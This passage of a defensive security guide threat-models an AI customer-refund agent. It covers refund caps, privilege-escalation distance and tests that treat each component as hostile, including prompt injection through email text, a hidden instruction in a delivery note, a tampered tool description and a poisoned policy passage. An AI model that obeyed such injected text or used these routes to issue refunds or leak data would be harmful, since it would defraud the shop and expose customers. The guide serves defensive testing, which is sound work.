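Isolation does not help with the cloud platform and helps only a little with the framework library. Moving the refund token into a small separate program would prevent the library from copying it, but the library could still request refunds because it shares a process with code that has to request them.

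The refund service therefore needs its own limit. If it accepts at most 20 refunds a day from the agent, none above €200, a compromised library can cause a loss of at most €4,000 a day. But if the count resets at midnight, an attacker could request 20 refunds just before and 20 just after, and take €8,000 within minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. If nobody notices for a week, the loss could still reach €28,000, so someone should compare refunds with customers' requests every day.

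The cap also lets an attacker disrupt the shop, since 20 false requests use up the day's allowance. The shop can have a person handle requests above the cap. That person should read the customer's original email in the mailbox, because a compromised library could have altered the agent's summary.

A limit on money doesn't stop the library from using the database login to copy every customer's order history. If the database allows the agent 500 lookups a day and each customer takes one lookup, copying 200,000 customers' records would take 400 days.

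The email server's result of one credential covers only what the server's code can copy. The server's text still enters the prompt, and the model might request a refund in response. Dehghantanha's proposed measure, privilege-escalation distance, includes such indirect routes. It is the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to a privileged action, and a higher number is meant to indicate more barriers. In the shared process, the email server can use the refund token directly, which is one step. In the isolated design, the server's text must pass through the prompt, the model and the orchestration code to reach the refund service, which makes four steps.

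However, the measure uses only the shortest route in the whole system. If the team counts the framework library as untrusted, the distance is one in both designs, and the result doesn't show the improvement to the email server. The basic version also counts every step equally, so adding a program that forwards requests without checking them would improve the score. The team should record the distance for each component separately and count only steps that include a check.

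According to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, isolation also adds complexity, slows responses and creates more work for the people who run the system. A small shop might begin with the email server, which is outside the trust boundary and exposed to customers' text.

### Assuming each component is hostile

To test the threat model, the team assumes that each outside component in turn is hostile and works out what would happen. The team includes reviewed copies, because a review can miss malicious code. For most components, the team can then swap in a harmless test version that attempts the attack, using a copy of the system with fake customers, money and credentials.

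| Component assumed hostile | What the test version does | Result the team wants |
|---|---|---|
| Framework library | Requests 25 refunds of €200 | The service pays 20 and sends five to a person |
| Hosted model | Proposes a refund to a new card and an email to a stranger | The checks reject both |
| Embedding model | Returns the wrong policy first for every search | A daily set of test searches fails and alerts the team |
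| Public dataset | Includes a passage with a false refund rule | The agent doesn't use it to support a decision |
| Email server | Looks for credentials, contacts a new address and changes a tool description | It finds only the mailbox token, the connection fails and the agent disables the tool |
| Skill | Tries to read credentials and delete logs | It finds no credentials and can't reach the logs |
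| Order database | Returns a delivery note with a hidden instruction | The note doesn't reach the prompt |
| Refund service | Pays one refund twice | The daily comparison reveals it |
| Cloud platform | Nothing, because the team can only work through this case on paper | The team can replace all five credentials without using the platform |

Microsoft also advises teams to consider what happens if some or all of their controls fail. The team can repeat each test with the main control switched off. If the refund service's cap fails, for example, the daily comparison should still reveal the false refunds, although the loss could be much larger by then. If nothing else limits or detects the attack, the shop depends on a single control and should consider adding another.

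The exercise can also measure how long it takes to contain an incident, which Dehghantanha suggests finding out through drills. If the team needs three hours to disable the refund token after an alert, an attacker could take at most €4,000 in that time with the cap in place. Without the cap, the loss would depend on how fast the refund service can make payments.

Two components may be hostile at once, perhaps because they share a publisher. Seven of the refund agent's components come from other companies, which makes 21 possible pairs. The team doesn't need to test every pair, and can start with those that share a publisher and those in which one component can read private data and the other can send it out.

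For each threat, the team should record whether anyone has tested the control against that attack. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a control to an attack, but only 278 of these (42%) included a direct assessment. They also found that few of the assessed controls gave strong protection. A control that sounds suitable may therefore have little evidence behind it, and a simple test on the shop's own system may be the best evidence available.

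### Signs of a poor threat model

One fault visible in the diagram is a single box marked "AI" that contains the model, the prompt, the memory and the tools. The team can't place a check between the model and the refund service if both are in the same box. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review*, slides from a 2026 security conference, puts input, tool use, memory and messages between agents in separate zones, and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary.

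Another fault is a diagram with no arrow for updates. To check for this, a reviewer can pick any third-party component and ask how its next version would reach the agent. If the diagram doesn't show the route, the team has probably modelled only the current version and would have missed the change in postmark-mcp.

A reviewer should also look for memory marked as trusted. The team may have applied the label because it runs the database, so the reviewer should open the ten newest entries and check who wrote the text behind each one. In the refund agent's store, most would have come from customers' emails.

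A less obvious mistake in the threat table is to record a vendor's assurance as a control. "The vendor is certified" may make an attack seem less likely, but it won't stop a compromised email server from copying messages. A reviewer can test each entry by asking whether it would still prevent, limit or reveal the attack if the vendor were the attacker. The refund cap and the restricted mailbox token would, but the vendor's certificate would not, so it belongs in a separate evidence column. The control entry should stay empty until the team has a control to put there.
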